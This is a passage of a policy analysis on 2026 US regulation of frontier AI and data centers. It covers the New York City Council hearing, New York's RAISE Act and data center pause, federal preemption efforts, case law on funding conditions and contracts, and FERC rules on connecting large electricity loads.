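All 51 members of the New York City Council met on October 5 for a hearing on the dangers of advanced AI. Speaker Julie Menin had invited the heads of five AI companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to send representatives after her office warned that it could subpoena them, according to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*. Meta sent a policy director. SpaceX's AI unit didn't cooperate, and Menin said she would ask a judge to enforce a subpoena.

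The best-known witness was Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic in September. He told the council that nobody yet knows how to control any AI system, and that humanity would more likely than not lose control on the current path. Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, testified by video.

Menin asked each company to estimate the risk of catastrophe as a number. OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer answered "I don't know" and added that a 1% chance would be as unacceptable as 20%. Menin called this "flippant at best", according to an Associated Press story that KSAT ran. The council was able to summon the companies, but the exchange gave it nothing it could check and didn't show that it could judge their answers.

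Shore News Network's *New York City Council Says AI Existential Threat* describes the bills under discussion:

- Companies could not market, sell or deploy certain AI models in the city without validation by an outside party and a way for a human to shut them down. Violations would cost up to $25,000 each.
- Employees and some contractors who report dangerous AI conduct would have whistleblower protection.
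- People could sue a company if they suffered harm from foreseeable misuse of its AI and the company had no reasonable safeguards.
- Members of the public could file complaints with the city's consumer agency and receive 25% of any money recovered.
- Companies would have to disclose certain safety incidents, and city agencies might have to report them within 24 hours.

None of these bills had become law by early October. The validation bill goes further than the RAISE Act because it would keep a model off the market until an outsider had checked it. Coxon thought a shutdown switch might help in the short term but wanted frontier AI development to slow down. No bill in the package deals with data centers.

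### Why the rules don't connect

Hochul promoted the data center pause and DIGIT in the same press release, so some readers may have taken them for one policy. *Hochul Adds New Restrictions to Data Center Development in New York* (Hallum, 2026) even described the RAISE Act's duties as rules for data center developers. But the act doesn't mention data centers or tax incentives, and Executive Order 62 has no terms on AI safety.

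| | RAISE Act | Executive Order 62 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | General Business Law | The governor's authority over state agencies, and environmental review law |
| Agencies | Department of Financial Services (DIGIT) and the attorney general | Environmental Conservation, Public Service and Empire State Development |
| Companies affected | Those that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations | Those that want to build or expand data centers of 50 megawatts or more |
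| Subject | Catastrophic risk from models | Electricity, water, air, noise and local benefits |
| Consequence | Fines | The permit has to wait |

The companies that build data centers are often not the ones that train AI models. Stream Data Centers, for example, could build the Genesee County project for a tenant that trains models, and the tenant wouldn't have to apply for a permit. The state may ask an applicant whether its project is a data center, but the order doesn't require the applicant to name the tenant. AI developers don't have to list their data centers or tax breaks in the disclosure statements they file with DIGIT. Hochul named six bodies that the agencies in charge of the pause must consult. The Department of Financial Services isn't one of them, although the list is open-ended.

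The two texts overlap only in exempting Empire AI, the state's own computing consortium, which both identify through the same section of the Economic Development Law. So the order does refer to an AI institution where the state wanted to protect one.

The RAISE Act lets DIGIT send incident reports and risk summaries to "other governmental entities", a phrase that isn't limited to New York. DIGIT could presumably warn Genesee County's development agency about a tenant, or Louisiana Economic Development about Meta. But it has no duty to do so, and an agency that received a warning would have no term in its deal to enforce.

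### Virginia, Illinois and California

In September 2026, Governor Abigail Spanberger of Virginia issued Executive Order 22, which creates a framework for data centers and an AI Task Force that will look for ways to make sure AI advances "safely and responsibly". Fox 5 DC's *Virginia introduces new AI data center regulations* lists safety among the framework's subjects, but the rules it describes concern local approval, energy, incentives and secrecy. The article mentions no role for the task force in decisions about data centers.

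Virginia's ban on nondisclosure agreements could still help. *America's biggest data center state faces new regulation* (Giella, 2026) reports that Spanberger banned these agreements between data centers and state agencies, and wants to extend the ban to local officials in 2027. That would remove one of the obstacles Louisiana officials faced in getting outside advice.

Illinois is best placed to link data center incentives to frontier AI oversight. Its SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027, requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, as New York does, and adds independent audits. Leddy reports in *Multistate Monitor* that Governor JB Pritzker also paused new agreements under the state's data center incentive program from July 1, 2026. When Illinois resumes signing them, it could require proof that a developer has passed its audit. This would avoid one of the objections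 to a similar condition in Louisiana, that officials in the incentive program would have to judge an AI model themselves.

California has had a frontier AI law, SB 53, since January 2026. It requires published frameworks, whistleblower protection and incident reports within 15 days. On September 21, Governor Gavin Newsom signed seven data center bills, which cover electricity costs, water, reporting and local review, according to CBS News' *California enacts data center laws giving communities more control over facilities*. All four states have taken up both AI safety and data centers, but none has made support for a data center depend on the safety conduct of the developer that uses it.

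### Is it enough to regulate developers directly?

Perhaps the missing link doesn't matter. A county can issue a building permit for a bank without checking the bank's reserves, because a financial regulator does that. Similarly, New York can regulate a frontier developer wherever it trains its models, and Genesee County doesn't need to understand the models. A safety term in a data center deal would cover less and might bind a landlord who has no control over the tenant's research. Dozens of contracts with different wording would also be harder to follow than one public law.

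The comparison with banks is weaker than it looks because banks have binding federal regulators and frontier developers mostly don't. The White House accord and federal testing are both voluntary. For now, direct regulation in the United States consists of a few states' laws, which the Trump administration wants Congress to override.

Another reason to use deal terms is that they can carry larger penalties. New York's state sales tax is 4%, so an exemption on $10 billion of servers is worth $400 million, more than 130 times the RAISE Act's maximum fine of $3 million for a repeated violation. A company might treat that fine as a cost of doing business, but it would think harder about losing the exemption.

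A company can also agree, in return for a tax break, to duties that a legislature would struggle to impose, such as warning users about inaccurate AI answers. In November 2026 Hochul vetoed a bill that would have required AI platforms to give these warnings, partly because it might violate free-speech protections (Campbell, 2026, *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*).

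A developer's consent doesn't guarantee that a condition is lawful, though. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a federal rule that required groups receiving AIDS funding to adopt a policy against prostitution, because the government was using the money to control their speech. In 1986 it stopped Wisconsin from refusing to buy from companies that had repeatedly broken federal labor law, because the state was using its purchases to punish conduct that federal law already covered. If Congress passed a frontier AI law, a developer could make the same argument against a safety clause in a tax deal. The clause would be easier to defend if it concerned the models in the subsidized building.

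Deal terms seem most useful as an addition to direct regulation. New York could, for instance, let a data center keep its tax exemption only while the developers using it comply with the RAISE Act. DIGIT would determine whether the developers comply, and the tax department would only need that finding. The data center's owner could pass the requirement on to tenants in the lease.

However, the states that have done most on AI may soon have few tax incentives left to attach conditions to. Hochul wants to repeal New York's sales-tax exemption for very large data centers in the 2027 session. Giella reports that Virginia has ended its tax break after it cost nearly $2 billion and the state gained 1,610 jobs. Ohio, Nebraska and Massachusetts have also paused or closed incentives. These states may have good budgetary reasons, but a state can't threaten to take away a tax break it no longer gives.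 Louisiana and Kentucky still have this leverage, but neither has used it to ask about AI safety.

### Why most localities could not follow New York City

New York City has advantages that few local governments share. Several of the companies it wants to regulate have offices there, and the council argues that its bills would cover any company with a presence in the city that serves its residents. The city also has a consumer agency that can investigate businesses. In November 2026 the council voted 44 to 5 to ban surveillance pricing (the use of personal data to charge customers different prices) and put that agency in charge of enforcement, according to Common Dreams' *New York City Fights 'Predatory Corporate Tactics' With Ban on Surveillance Pricing*. Even so, no court has tested whether a city can keep a frontier model off its market.

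In early May 2026, officials in Hill County, Texas, took a more modest step, voting 3 to 2 to stop new data centers in unincorporated areas for a year after residents complained about water, electricity and roads. A company with rights to buy 800 acres sued in federal court, arguing that the pause had destroyed the value of those rights and that Texas counties have only the powers state law gives them, which don't include pausing development. The county repealed the pause and now requires developers to disclose a project's effects on infrastructure, traffic and local resources before they build.

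K&L Gates argues in *Facing a Federal Lawsuit, Texas County Repeals Blanket Pause* (2026) that the repeal appears to confirm the limits on county power. But the firm advises investors in such projects, and the county may have repealed the pause only to avoid an expensive case, since the court hadn't ruled on the question. K&L Gates also doubts that the county has authority for the new disclosure process. If a county may not be able to require a traffic study, it would have little hope of defending a question about a tenant's AI models.

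West Virginia had already settled the matter by banning local limits. The Regulatory Review reports that the legislature justified the ban by citing competition with China and the threat of cyberattacks. It took a decision away from local officials on national security grounds but did not assign anyone to check whether a particular data center or its users were secure. A county might still attach a safety condition to a tax break it was free to refuse, but the company could argue that the condition was a forbidden limit.

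States can also block local AI rules. California's SB 53 has a clause, absent from New York's RAISE Act, that overrides any new city or county ordinance on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. Los Angeles therefore couldn't pass a version of New York City's validation bill that covered those developers.

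## The federal campaign against state AI laws and its exemption for data centers

California can stop Los Angeles from writing its own frontier AI rules because states have broad power over their cities. The federal government has no such general power over states, so to stop them from regulating AI it has to pass a valid law, win a lawsuit or offer them money with conditions attached. Since 2025, the Trump administration and its allies in Congress have tried all three.

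In 2025 Republicans in Congress put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into their budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove it. A later attempt to add preemption of state AI laws to the annual defense bill also failed. At one point Congress considered making some federal funds conditional on states not enforcing their AI laws, according to *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. President Trump then acted without Congress.

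### The December 2025 order

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. It appeared in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He wanted one "minimally burdensome national standard" to replace the states' separate rules. A president can't repeal a state law, and the law firm Pillsbury advised that state AI laws remain in effect until the state changes them, federal law preempts them or a court strikes them down. Trump instead gave federal officials a series of tasks:

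- The attorney general had 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force that does nothing except challenge state AI laws in court.
- The commerce secretary had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws, and had to make the states on it ineligible for part of the federal broadband money.
- Other agencies had to work out whether they could attach similar conditions to their own grants.
- The chairmen of the Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had to consider how federal rules on disclosure and deception might override state laws.
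- Two White House advisers had to draft a law for Congress that would preempt conflicting state laws.

Trump's main example of a bad state law was Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, but frontier safety laws could be targeted too. The commerce secretary's list must include laws that may unconstitutionally "compel AI developers or deployers to disclose or report information", and New York's RAISE Act mainly requires disclosure.

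### What the exemption covers

The exemption for data centers is in the instructions to the two advisers. They may not propose preempting "otherwise lawful State AI laws" on child safety, on state governments' own purchase and use of AI, or on "AI compute and data center infrastructure, other than generally applicable permitting reforms".

The last six words narrow the exemption. A generally applicable reform presumably means one for building projects of all kinds, such as a time limit on environmental permits, which could cut short a pause like New York's. The advisers may recommend permitting reforms but don't have to. *Fight Federal Preemption to Preserve Local and State Authority over AI Regulation*, from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, therefore overstates the effect of these words by treating them as a plan to preempt local authority.

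The bigger problem is that the exemption limits only the draft law. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI and crypto, had promised online that preemption "would not force communities to host data centers they don't want". But *President Trump's AI National Policy Executive Order Is an Unambiguous Threat*, from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, finds that the task force may still sue a state over a data center law and that agencies may still withhold grants because of one. The center argues that an exemption from lawsuits and funding cuts would have been an "easy inclusion".

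The wording of the order supports this reading. Trump never defines "State AI laws", but he counts data center laws among them when he exempts them from the draft. He uses the same phrase, with no exemption, to set the task force's targets. Suing over a water or noise rule would be strange, though, and the administration's best-known targets in 2026 were laws about AI systems. A state would be most at risk if it made a data center tax break depend on how the tenant tests its models, because the administration could call that an onerous AI law regardless of what it had promised about buildings.

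### The March 2026 framework

The advisers' draft became the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a four-page set of recommendations published on March 20. The framework recommends that Congress preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" and, in particular, stop states from regulating AI development, which the administration calls "an inherently interstate phenomenon with key foreign policy and national security implications". It also recommends that states not be allowed to penalize developers when others use their models to break the law.

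States would keep their general laws against fraud and harm to children and consumers, their rules for their own use of AI, and their zoning laws and other authority over where AI infrastructure goes. Trump's order had exempted state laws on data center infrastructure as a whole, but the framework mentions only its placement and doesn't address tax breaks or the terms states attach to them.

The administration would therefore let states regulate data centers but not the development of AI models. It asks Congress to give national security agencies enough technical capacity to understand frontier models, but asks it not to create any new federal rulemaking body for AI. Federal testing under Executive Order 14409 is voluntary. If Congress followed these recommendations and did nothing else, states would lose the power to regulate how companies develop frontier models, and no federal agency would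 gain it.

### How far Washington can go in withholding money

Trump's broadband threat concerns the Broadband Equity Access and Deployment program (BEAD), which Congress created in 2021 to connect places with poor internet service. The threat covers only the program's "non-deployment" funds, which don't pay for building networks, and it applies only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". Two Supreme Court cases largely determine that extent.

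In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the drinking-age case described earlier, the Court let Congress withhold 5% of certain highway funds and set several tests for conditions on federal funding. The spending must serve the general welfare. Congress must state the condition clearly, so that states know what they are accepting. The condition must relate to the purpose of the federal program, and it may not push a state into doing something unconstitutional. The Court added that financial pressure could at some point become compulsion, but that a 5% loss fell far short of that.

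In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), the Medicaid case, the Supreme Court found that Congress had gone too far. States had to extend this health program for people with low incomes to many more adults or lose all their existing Medicaid funding. Chief Justice John Roberts called this "a gun to the head". A state stood to lose more than 10% of its overall budget, whereas South Dakota had risked less than half of 1%. The Court let the expansion go ahead but barred the federal government from taking existing funds away from states that refused it.

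The *NFIB* argument doesn't help states much because BEAD money is a small part of their budgets. The other tests are harder for the administration to meet. Congress didn't mention AI laws when it created the program, so states had no clear notice. Trump told the Commerce Department to describe how a patchwork of AI laws threatens broadband networks, apparently to prepare for the relatedness test, but Colorado's discrimination law has little connection to fiber-optic cable.

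A more basic objection is that both cases were about conditions Congress had written, and a president can't add his own to money Congress has already granted. In 2018 a federal appeals court ruled against Trump for this reason when he tried to withhold grants from cities that limited their cooperation with immigration officers. The order only tells agencies to find out whether they may condition their grants, which suggests its drafters knew of the problem.

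Congress could use the same tool to coordinate data center deals. For example, it could offer new money for power lines to states whose data center incentives require frontier developers to share safety tests with the federal testing center. This condition would be clear in advance and plausibly related to the program. States could turn the money down, and some probably would.

### What the campaign has achieved

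By December 2026 Congress had not passed a preemption law. The administration has had more success pressuring states. In February a White House office wrote to a Republican leader in the Utah Senate that a frontier AI bill in the state was "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In Colorado, the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the state's AI discrimination law. In May, before any court had ruled, the legislature replaced it with a weaker law based on notices.

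Other states ignored the threats. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law over the objections of a technology trade group, and New York completed the RAISE Act a week after the White House published its framework. In July the FTC asked for comments on a statement that federal law implicitly overrides laws like Colorado's where they conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no power to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

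Two House proposals would preempt state AI laws by statute, which the president can't do by executive order. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page draft released on June 4, would preempt state laws on the development of AI models for three years and give the federal testing center $100 million a year, ten times its current budget, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states opposed the preemption. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) calls the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but says it would do more harm than good as written because the preemption is so broad.

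Its authors, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, followed it in July with a narrower bill. *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require large developers to publish safety frameworks and undergo annual audits. The commerce secretary could suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk for up to 45 days at first, then for renewable 90-day periods. In exchange, states and their subdivisions could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets.

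After the Democrats won the midterm elections, Trahan proposed on November 19 to turn the clause into "floor preemption", which would keep state laws that protect people more than the federal law does. Lau and colleagues report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who hadn't agreed to the changes by December 1. She hasn't released the full text, and it is unclear who would decide whether a state law is more protective.

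The current bills expire when the new Congress begins in January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, and they will lack the two-thirds majority needed to override a veto in either chamber. Any preemption law will therefore need some Republican votes, and many more if Trump vetoes it. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that at a panel on December 1, a Utah legislator and the director of EPIC both doubted that Congress would enact a comprehensive AI law within a year, while the head of a technology trade group expected some movement.

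### Would preemption reach a term in a county's contract?

Suppose a county offers the owner of a data center a ten-year tax abatement worth $40 million. The owner will lease the building to a company that trains frontier models. The county adds a term to the agreement: every year, the owner must show that the tenant has passed a safety audit by an outside firm. If the tenant fails, the abatement ends and the owner repays that year's tax. (The county and its agreement are invented.)

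No federal statute currently prevents the county from bargaining over such terms, and an executive order can't override a contract. The county's main worry is whether state law lets it bargain over them at all, as Hill County's experience in Texas suggests.

If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act as introduced, its preemption clause would cover "any law, regulation, order, or other requirement" of a state or political subdivision, including counties. The clause applies to three areas, one of which is outside audits. The bill protects state rules on the purchase and use of AI by state governments but doesn't mention tax abatements. A developer would argue that Congress deliberately protected only one kind of government deal.

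The county can make two arguments from the text. First, the obligation falls on the building's owner, who isn't an AI developer, though this argument fails when the developer owns the building, as Meta does in Louisiana. Second, nobody "imposes" a term that a company accepts in return for $40 million. Whether a court accepted the second argument would depend on whether the county was regulating or just doing business, a question the Supreme Court has considered in two labor cases.

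The first is *Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould* (1986), which concerned Wisconsin's refusal to buy from repeat violators of federal labor law. The state argued that it was only choosing its suppliers, as any customer may. The Court unanimously held that Wisconsin was using its spending power to regulate, because the purpose of its refusal was to punish and deter violations.

In the second, *Boston Harbor* (1993), a court had ordered a Massachusetts agency to clean up the harbor. The agency's project manager negotiated an agreement with the construction unions that ruled out strikes, and the agency required every contractor to accept it. Contractors sued, and the Court unanimously sided with the agency. Preemption ordinarily applies only when a state regulates, and a state that owns a project may make the kind of deal a private owner would make to get the work done. Unlike Wisconsin,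 the agency cared about how contractors behaved on its own project.

To tell the cases apart, lower courts often ask whether the government is pursuing its own interest in getting goods or services efficiently, as a private party would, and whether the condition is narrow enough to show that it addresses a particular project rather than a general policy.

The audit term does badly on the first question if the county's aim is to protect the world from dangerous models, but better if the county can show that its own money is at stake. A federal order suspending the tenant's model could empty the building, and a county that had spent millions on roads and water lines would lose the tax revenue it had counted on. In 2004 a federal appeals court accepted a similar argument from Pittsburgh, which had helped finance a hotel and required its operator to sign an agreement on union organizing to avoid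 labor disputes. But in 1997 the Supreme Court refused to treat a property tax exemption as participation in the market. That case was about discrimination against interstate commerce, not preemption, but a developer would cite it.

The county could improve its chances by rewriting the term.

| Version of the term | The county's best argument | Its main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Abatement; the audit covers all the developer's work | The owner agreed to it | It resembles Wisconsin's policy, because it reaches conduct unconnected with the county |
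| Abatement; the audit covers only models trained or run in the building | It protects the county's investment in one project | Waiving a tax is something only governments do |
| Lease of county land, with the same narrow audit | The county is an owner, as in *Boston Harbor* | Congress can still override it if it says so plainly |
| Abatement that ends if the developer fails its federal audit | It creates no new obligation | It adds a local penalty to a federal law, which was Wisconsin's mistake |

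The lease looks safest because Louisiana owned the Hyperion site before Meta chose it, so the state could have asked for such a term as the landowner, not only as the authority granting the tax exemption. Under Trahan's proposed floor, the county could also argue that its term is more protective than federal law, but her summary is about state laws and doesn't settle whether a county's contract would count.

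### Senator Warner's two bills

Congress can remove this uncertainty by naming contracts in the statute, as Senator Mark Warner's Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act does. The bill, part of a package he presented on July 21, 2026, would void any confidentiality clause that restricts the disclosures it requires and would preempt contrary state contract law. Its text would clearly cover a county's agreement without relying on *Gould*.

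The bill covers data centers with a power demand of 25 megawatts or more, whether or not they are used for AI. At least 180 days before a new one opens, its operator would have to report to the Energy Department and the Environmental Protection Agency the site's expected water and electricity use, backup power and distance from neighboring property. Operators of existing sites would report every year, and the agencies would publish the data. Operators could be fined up to $50,000 a day for careless failures to report and up to $100,000 a day for deliberate ones. King & Spalding points out that the draft doesn't specify which federal agency would collect the fines in states that choose not to enforce the law themselves.

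This would help officials less than it appears to. The bill voids only clauses that block the required disclosures, which cover a building's resources and surroundings. King & Spalding's list of those disclosures doesn't include the tenant, the models or, despite the bill's name, state and local tax breaks. A report 180 days before opening would also come long after a county had signed the tax abatement.

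Warner's other main bill, the Secure AI Act, would require developers to give the NSA access to a frontier model before release, including its weights (the numbers set by training that determine its behavior) and the software needed to run it. The bill defines a frontier model by what it can do instead of how much computing went into it, and a new board at NIST, the federal standards institute, would design the tests. Developers would also enter their models in a public registry. The NSA could share advice on security threats, but developers wouldn't have to follow it.

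Under one bill, the Energy Department would learn how much power a campus uses, and under the other, the NSA would learn what a model can do, but neither agency would learn which models a given campus trains. Warner could link the bills by adding a line to the model registry for the data centers where the developer trained the model. A federal official could then look up where a dangerous model was trained, and a county could look up its own tenant. Publishing those locations would tell foreign spies where to look, so the line might have to be confidential.

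King & Spalding thought the bills were unlikely to pass in their current form before the session ended, but expected the issues to return in 2027.

### Federal coordination or local authority

Warner's bills would provide for collecting information but give counties no guidance on using it. Trisha Ray of the Atlantic Council, a foreign policy think tank, suggested in July 2025 that the federal government should also coordinate. Under her proposal, the Energy Department would run an AI Data Center Monitoring Initiative with other federal agencies, including NIST, and state energy offices. The initiative would have no regulatory powers, but companies would have to report to it to receive federal or state incentives.

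Ray was worried about overbuilding. If demand for AI disappoints, ordinary electricity customers will pay for power plants that nobody needs, and no single state can see the national total. Her plan doesn't cover model safety, but it would create a regular channel between state offices and NIST, which houses the federal testing center, and that channel could also be used for questions about models. Congress would have to persuade or pay the states to take part, since it can't order them to change their incentive programs.

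Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, wants federal law to decide where data centers go. In *America's AI future needs a national strategy* (2026), he argues that when New York refuses data centers, they end up in rural places that are worse at bargaining with developers, and that communities should not be "bargaining in isolation". In *States shouldn't reap AI benefits without bearing costs* (Washington Examiner, 2026), he also urges courts to strike down state bans, citing old cases in which the Supreme Court stopped Iowa from banning long trucks and Arizona from banning long trains.

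The bargaining argument is good, and Louisiana's secret negotiations illustrate the problem. The legal argument is weaker. Iowa and Arizona obstructed traffic that had to cross them, while a state that pauses construction leaves companies free to build in neighboring states. In 2023 the Court also upheld a California law on pork even though most of the cost fell on farmers in other states. Congress would have to pass Frazier's federal plan. Meanwhile, the administration has tried to get around local refusals by promoting data centers on federal land, which several Democrats want to forbid, according to American Journal News' *Dems take first steps to curb data center expansion* (2026).

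AI Now takes the opposite side and wants Congress to block federal attempts to preempt state and local power. It argues that AI and data centers should be regulated together, so that a community can refuse a data center because of the technology it serves. This connects the two subjects more directly than anything in the federal proposals. But AI Now focuses mainly on workers, tenants and communities of color harmed by the use of AI, and it doesn't explain how a county commission would judge whether a model could help somebody attack a power grid.

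## Electricity: how federal law reaches state utility commissions

The Federal Power Act of 1935 divides authority over electricity between the federal government and the states. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), an independent agency, regulates wholesale sales, in which one company sells power to another for resale. It also regulates interstate transmission, which covers nearly all high-voltage lines outside Texas because the eastern and western grids each span many states. State utility commissions regulate power plants, local distribution lines, and retail sales to the customers who use the power.

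### Two regulators for one power deal

A large data center needs decisions from both state and federal regulators. Meta buys power for Hyperion from Entergy Louisiana at retail, so the state commission reviews the contract and the gas plants. But Entergy belongs to the Midcontinent Independent System Operator, one of six regional grid operators that run high-voltage networks and power markets under FERC's supervision. FERC approves that operator's transmission rates, and the Louisiana commission decides how to divide the resulting costs among Entergy's customers.

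| Part of the deal | Who decides |
|---|---|
| The price and terms on which the utility sells power to the data center | State commission |
| A new power plant to serve it | State commission, in states like Louisiana that review new plants |
| Power that the utility buys from other companies | FERC regulates the price |
| New high-voltage lines | FERC approves the transmission rates; the state commission divides the cost among retail customers |
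| The data center's location | State and local governments |
| Its connection to a high-voltage line | Disputed since 2025 |

### When a state's support contract crosses the line

In *Hughes v. Talen Energy Marketing* (2016), the Supreme Court struck down a 20-year contract that Maryland, fearing shortages, had ordered its utilities to sign with a developer to get a gas plant built. The developer had to sell the plant's capacity (a promise to have power available in a future year) in an auction run by PJM Interconnection, the grid operator for 13 states and the District of Columbia. FERC supervises that auction and treats its price as the lawful wholesale rate.

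The contract guaranteed the developer a price different from the auction price, as long as its capacity sold in the auction. If the contract price were $100 per unit of capacity and the auction price were $60, the utilities would pay the developer the missing $40 and recover it from their customers. If the auction price were $120, the developer would pay back $20. The justices held unanimously that Maryland had set a wholesale rate, which only FERC may do.

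The Court kept its ruling in *Hughes* narrow, saying it was not judging other ways for states to encourage new plants, such as tax incentives, land grants and direct subsidies. Most support for data centers takes one of these forms, so it is not at risk under *Hughes*. A state would face legal trouble if it attracted a data center by guaranteeing a nearby plant a fixed price for what it sold in PJM's auction.

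Maryland's contract failed even though no statute mentioned such contracts, because FERC already regulated the rate. Nobody regulates the training of frontier models in a comparable way, so a safety condition in a power deal wouldn't fail for this reason today.

### The fight over connecting large loads

In October 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright invoked a rarely used authority to propose a rule to FERC, and asked for a final decision by April 30, 2026. Under the proposal, FERC would take charge of connecting new loads (customers' demand for power) above 20 megawatts directly to interstate transmission lines. Large customers would pay the full cost of the grid upgrades they required. Those that agreed to cut their consumption on request, or brought their own power plants, would get faster studies of their connection requests.

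Wright reasoned that FERC already sets the terms on which power plants connect to these lines, so it could do the same for customers. States would keep control of retail prices and where data centers go. The National Association of Regulatory Utility Commissioners, which represents the state commissions, replied that the Federal Power Act leaves retail service to the states, and that connecting a customer is part of serving it. The two sides disagree about whether a new connection is mainly a use of the transmission line or the first step in a retail sale.

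A state commission that controls the connection has leverage, because it can make a company wait or accept conditions. If federal rules governed the connection, a state could hardly delay one data center because of its tenant's safety record, since FERC must prevent undue discrimination between users of the transmission system.

On June 18, 2026, seven weeks after Wright's date, FERC sent each of the six grid operators a "show cause" order instead of imposing a national rule. Each order required the operator to justify its existing rules for large loads or propose new ones. The orders cover subjects including clearer applications, protection for other customers from the cost of upgrades, and service for customers that can reduce their use (Holland & Knight, *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders*, 2026). FERC said that retail service, siting and retail rates would stay with the states.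 The orders gave the administration less than it wanted but put the operators on a "short leash", according to *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026). Commissioner David LaCerte promised that FERC would dictate solutions if the operators failed (Howland, *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*, 2026).

The economists Jeff Makholm and Laura Olive doubt that this will work. According to Mondaq's *“Large Loads”—Meaning Data Centers—Won't Wait*, they argue that FERC skipped the public comment a new rule would have required, and that grid operators are neither independent nor disinterested. The orders also leave out regions without a grid operator, including most of the Southeast.

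In October FERC rejected most of a plan by the grid operator PJM to make large new users arrange extra power or risk being the first to lose it in an emergency. FERC rejected those parts because they intruded on state jurisdiction and appeared discriminatory (Howland 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). Commissioner David Rosner agreed that data centers without critical functions should lose power before ordinary customers, but said that state regulators must write that rule, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*. FERC let PJM keep a registry in which utilities report sites that use large amounts of power.

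All six operators had answered the June orders by December 1, and their proposals differ. New England's operator would require customers that want guaranteed service to bring new power supply. The Southwest Power Pool, which covers much of the Great Plains, would share the cost of upgrades across its region up to $500,000 per megawatt or $25 million, whichever is less. A 40-megawatt data center could have up to $20 million of its upgrade costs shared, while a 1,000-megawatt one could have only $25 million shared and would pay the rest itself. PJM wants some of its changes to take effect on March 16, 2027. FERC has yet to rule on the proposals, and Holland & Knight sees no sign of a single national approach.

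### The duty to consider

Congress can also reach state commissions through the Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act of 1978. The act lists federal standards for electric utilities, such as charging different prices at different times of day. For each standard, a commission must give public notice, hold a hearing and decide in writing whether adopting the standard would serve the act's purposes of saving energy, using utilities' resources efficiently and charging customers fairly. The commission may refuse to adopt a standard, but it must publish its reasons. The energy secretary and any customer of the utility may take part in the hearing.

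Mississippi and its utility commission sued, and a federal trial judge found the duty unconstitutional. The Supreme Court reversed his ruling 5–4 in *FERC v. Mississippi* (1982). Justice Harry Blackmun wrote for the majority that Congress could have taken over the regulation of private utilities entirely, but had chosen the milder course of letting states continue to regulate if they considered the federal standards. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor objected that the act drafted state commissions into a "national bureaucratic army".

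The Court later became much stricter about federal orders to states, as its rulings on background checks for gun buyers and on sports betting show, but it didn't overrule the Mississippi case. Its 1997 decision on background checks distinguished requiring states to consider a standard from requiring them to carry one out. Congress has kept requiring states to consider standards, and in 2021 it added ones on charging electric vehicles and on rewarding customers who cut their demand.

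In 2026 Representatives Gabe Evans, a Republican, and Kathy Castor, a Democrat, proposed a standard for data centers. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved their Ratepayer Protection Act on July 21, according to Davidson (2026), in *House committee approves data center energy bill*. It covers data centers with a peak demand of 100 megawatts or more that sign or request a supply contract after the bill becomes law. U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9340* (2026) gives the standard's two parts:

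- The data center's rate must recover the full cost of any power plant or line that it makes necessary, even if it ends its contract early.
- The utility must obtain money or financial guarantees from the data center before it builds.

Commissions would have a year to start considering the standard and two years to decide. The bill exempts any state that has already adopted a comparable standard or held a proceeding on one, or whose legislature has voted on one, even if it voted no.

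Critics called the bill largely symbolic because commissions could legally refuse the standard, American Journal News reported. Google and Microsoft backed it, according to E&E News' *House committee narrows data center energy bill*, which may mean they expected it to cost them little or had already agreed to pay. A hearing can still have some effect, since a commissioner who must explain a refusal in public will find it harder to ignore electric bills. States didn't need Congress to get started. Pennsylvania's commission has published a model tariff for customers of 50 megawatts or more, described in K&L Gates' *Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission Adopts Model Interconnection Tariff For Large Load Customers* (2026). Customers would commit to at least five years after a ramp-up period and owe minimum charges even if they suspended service.

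### A voluntary pledge and a binding law

Evans presented his bill as a way to write the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge into law. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the pledge in March 2026, promising to pay for the power plants and grid upgrades their data centers need. Several utilities signed later.

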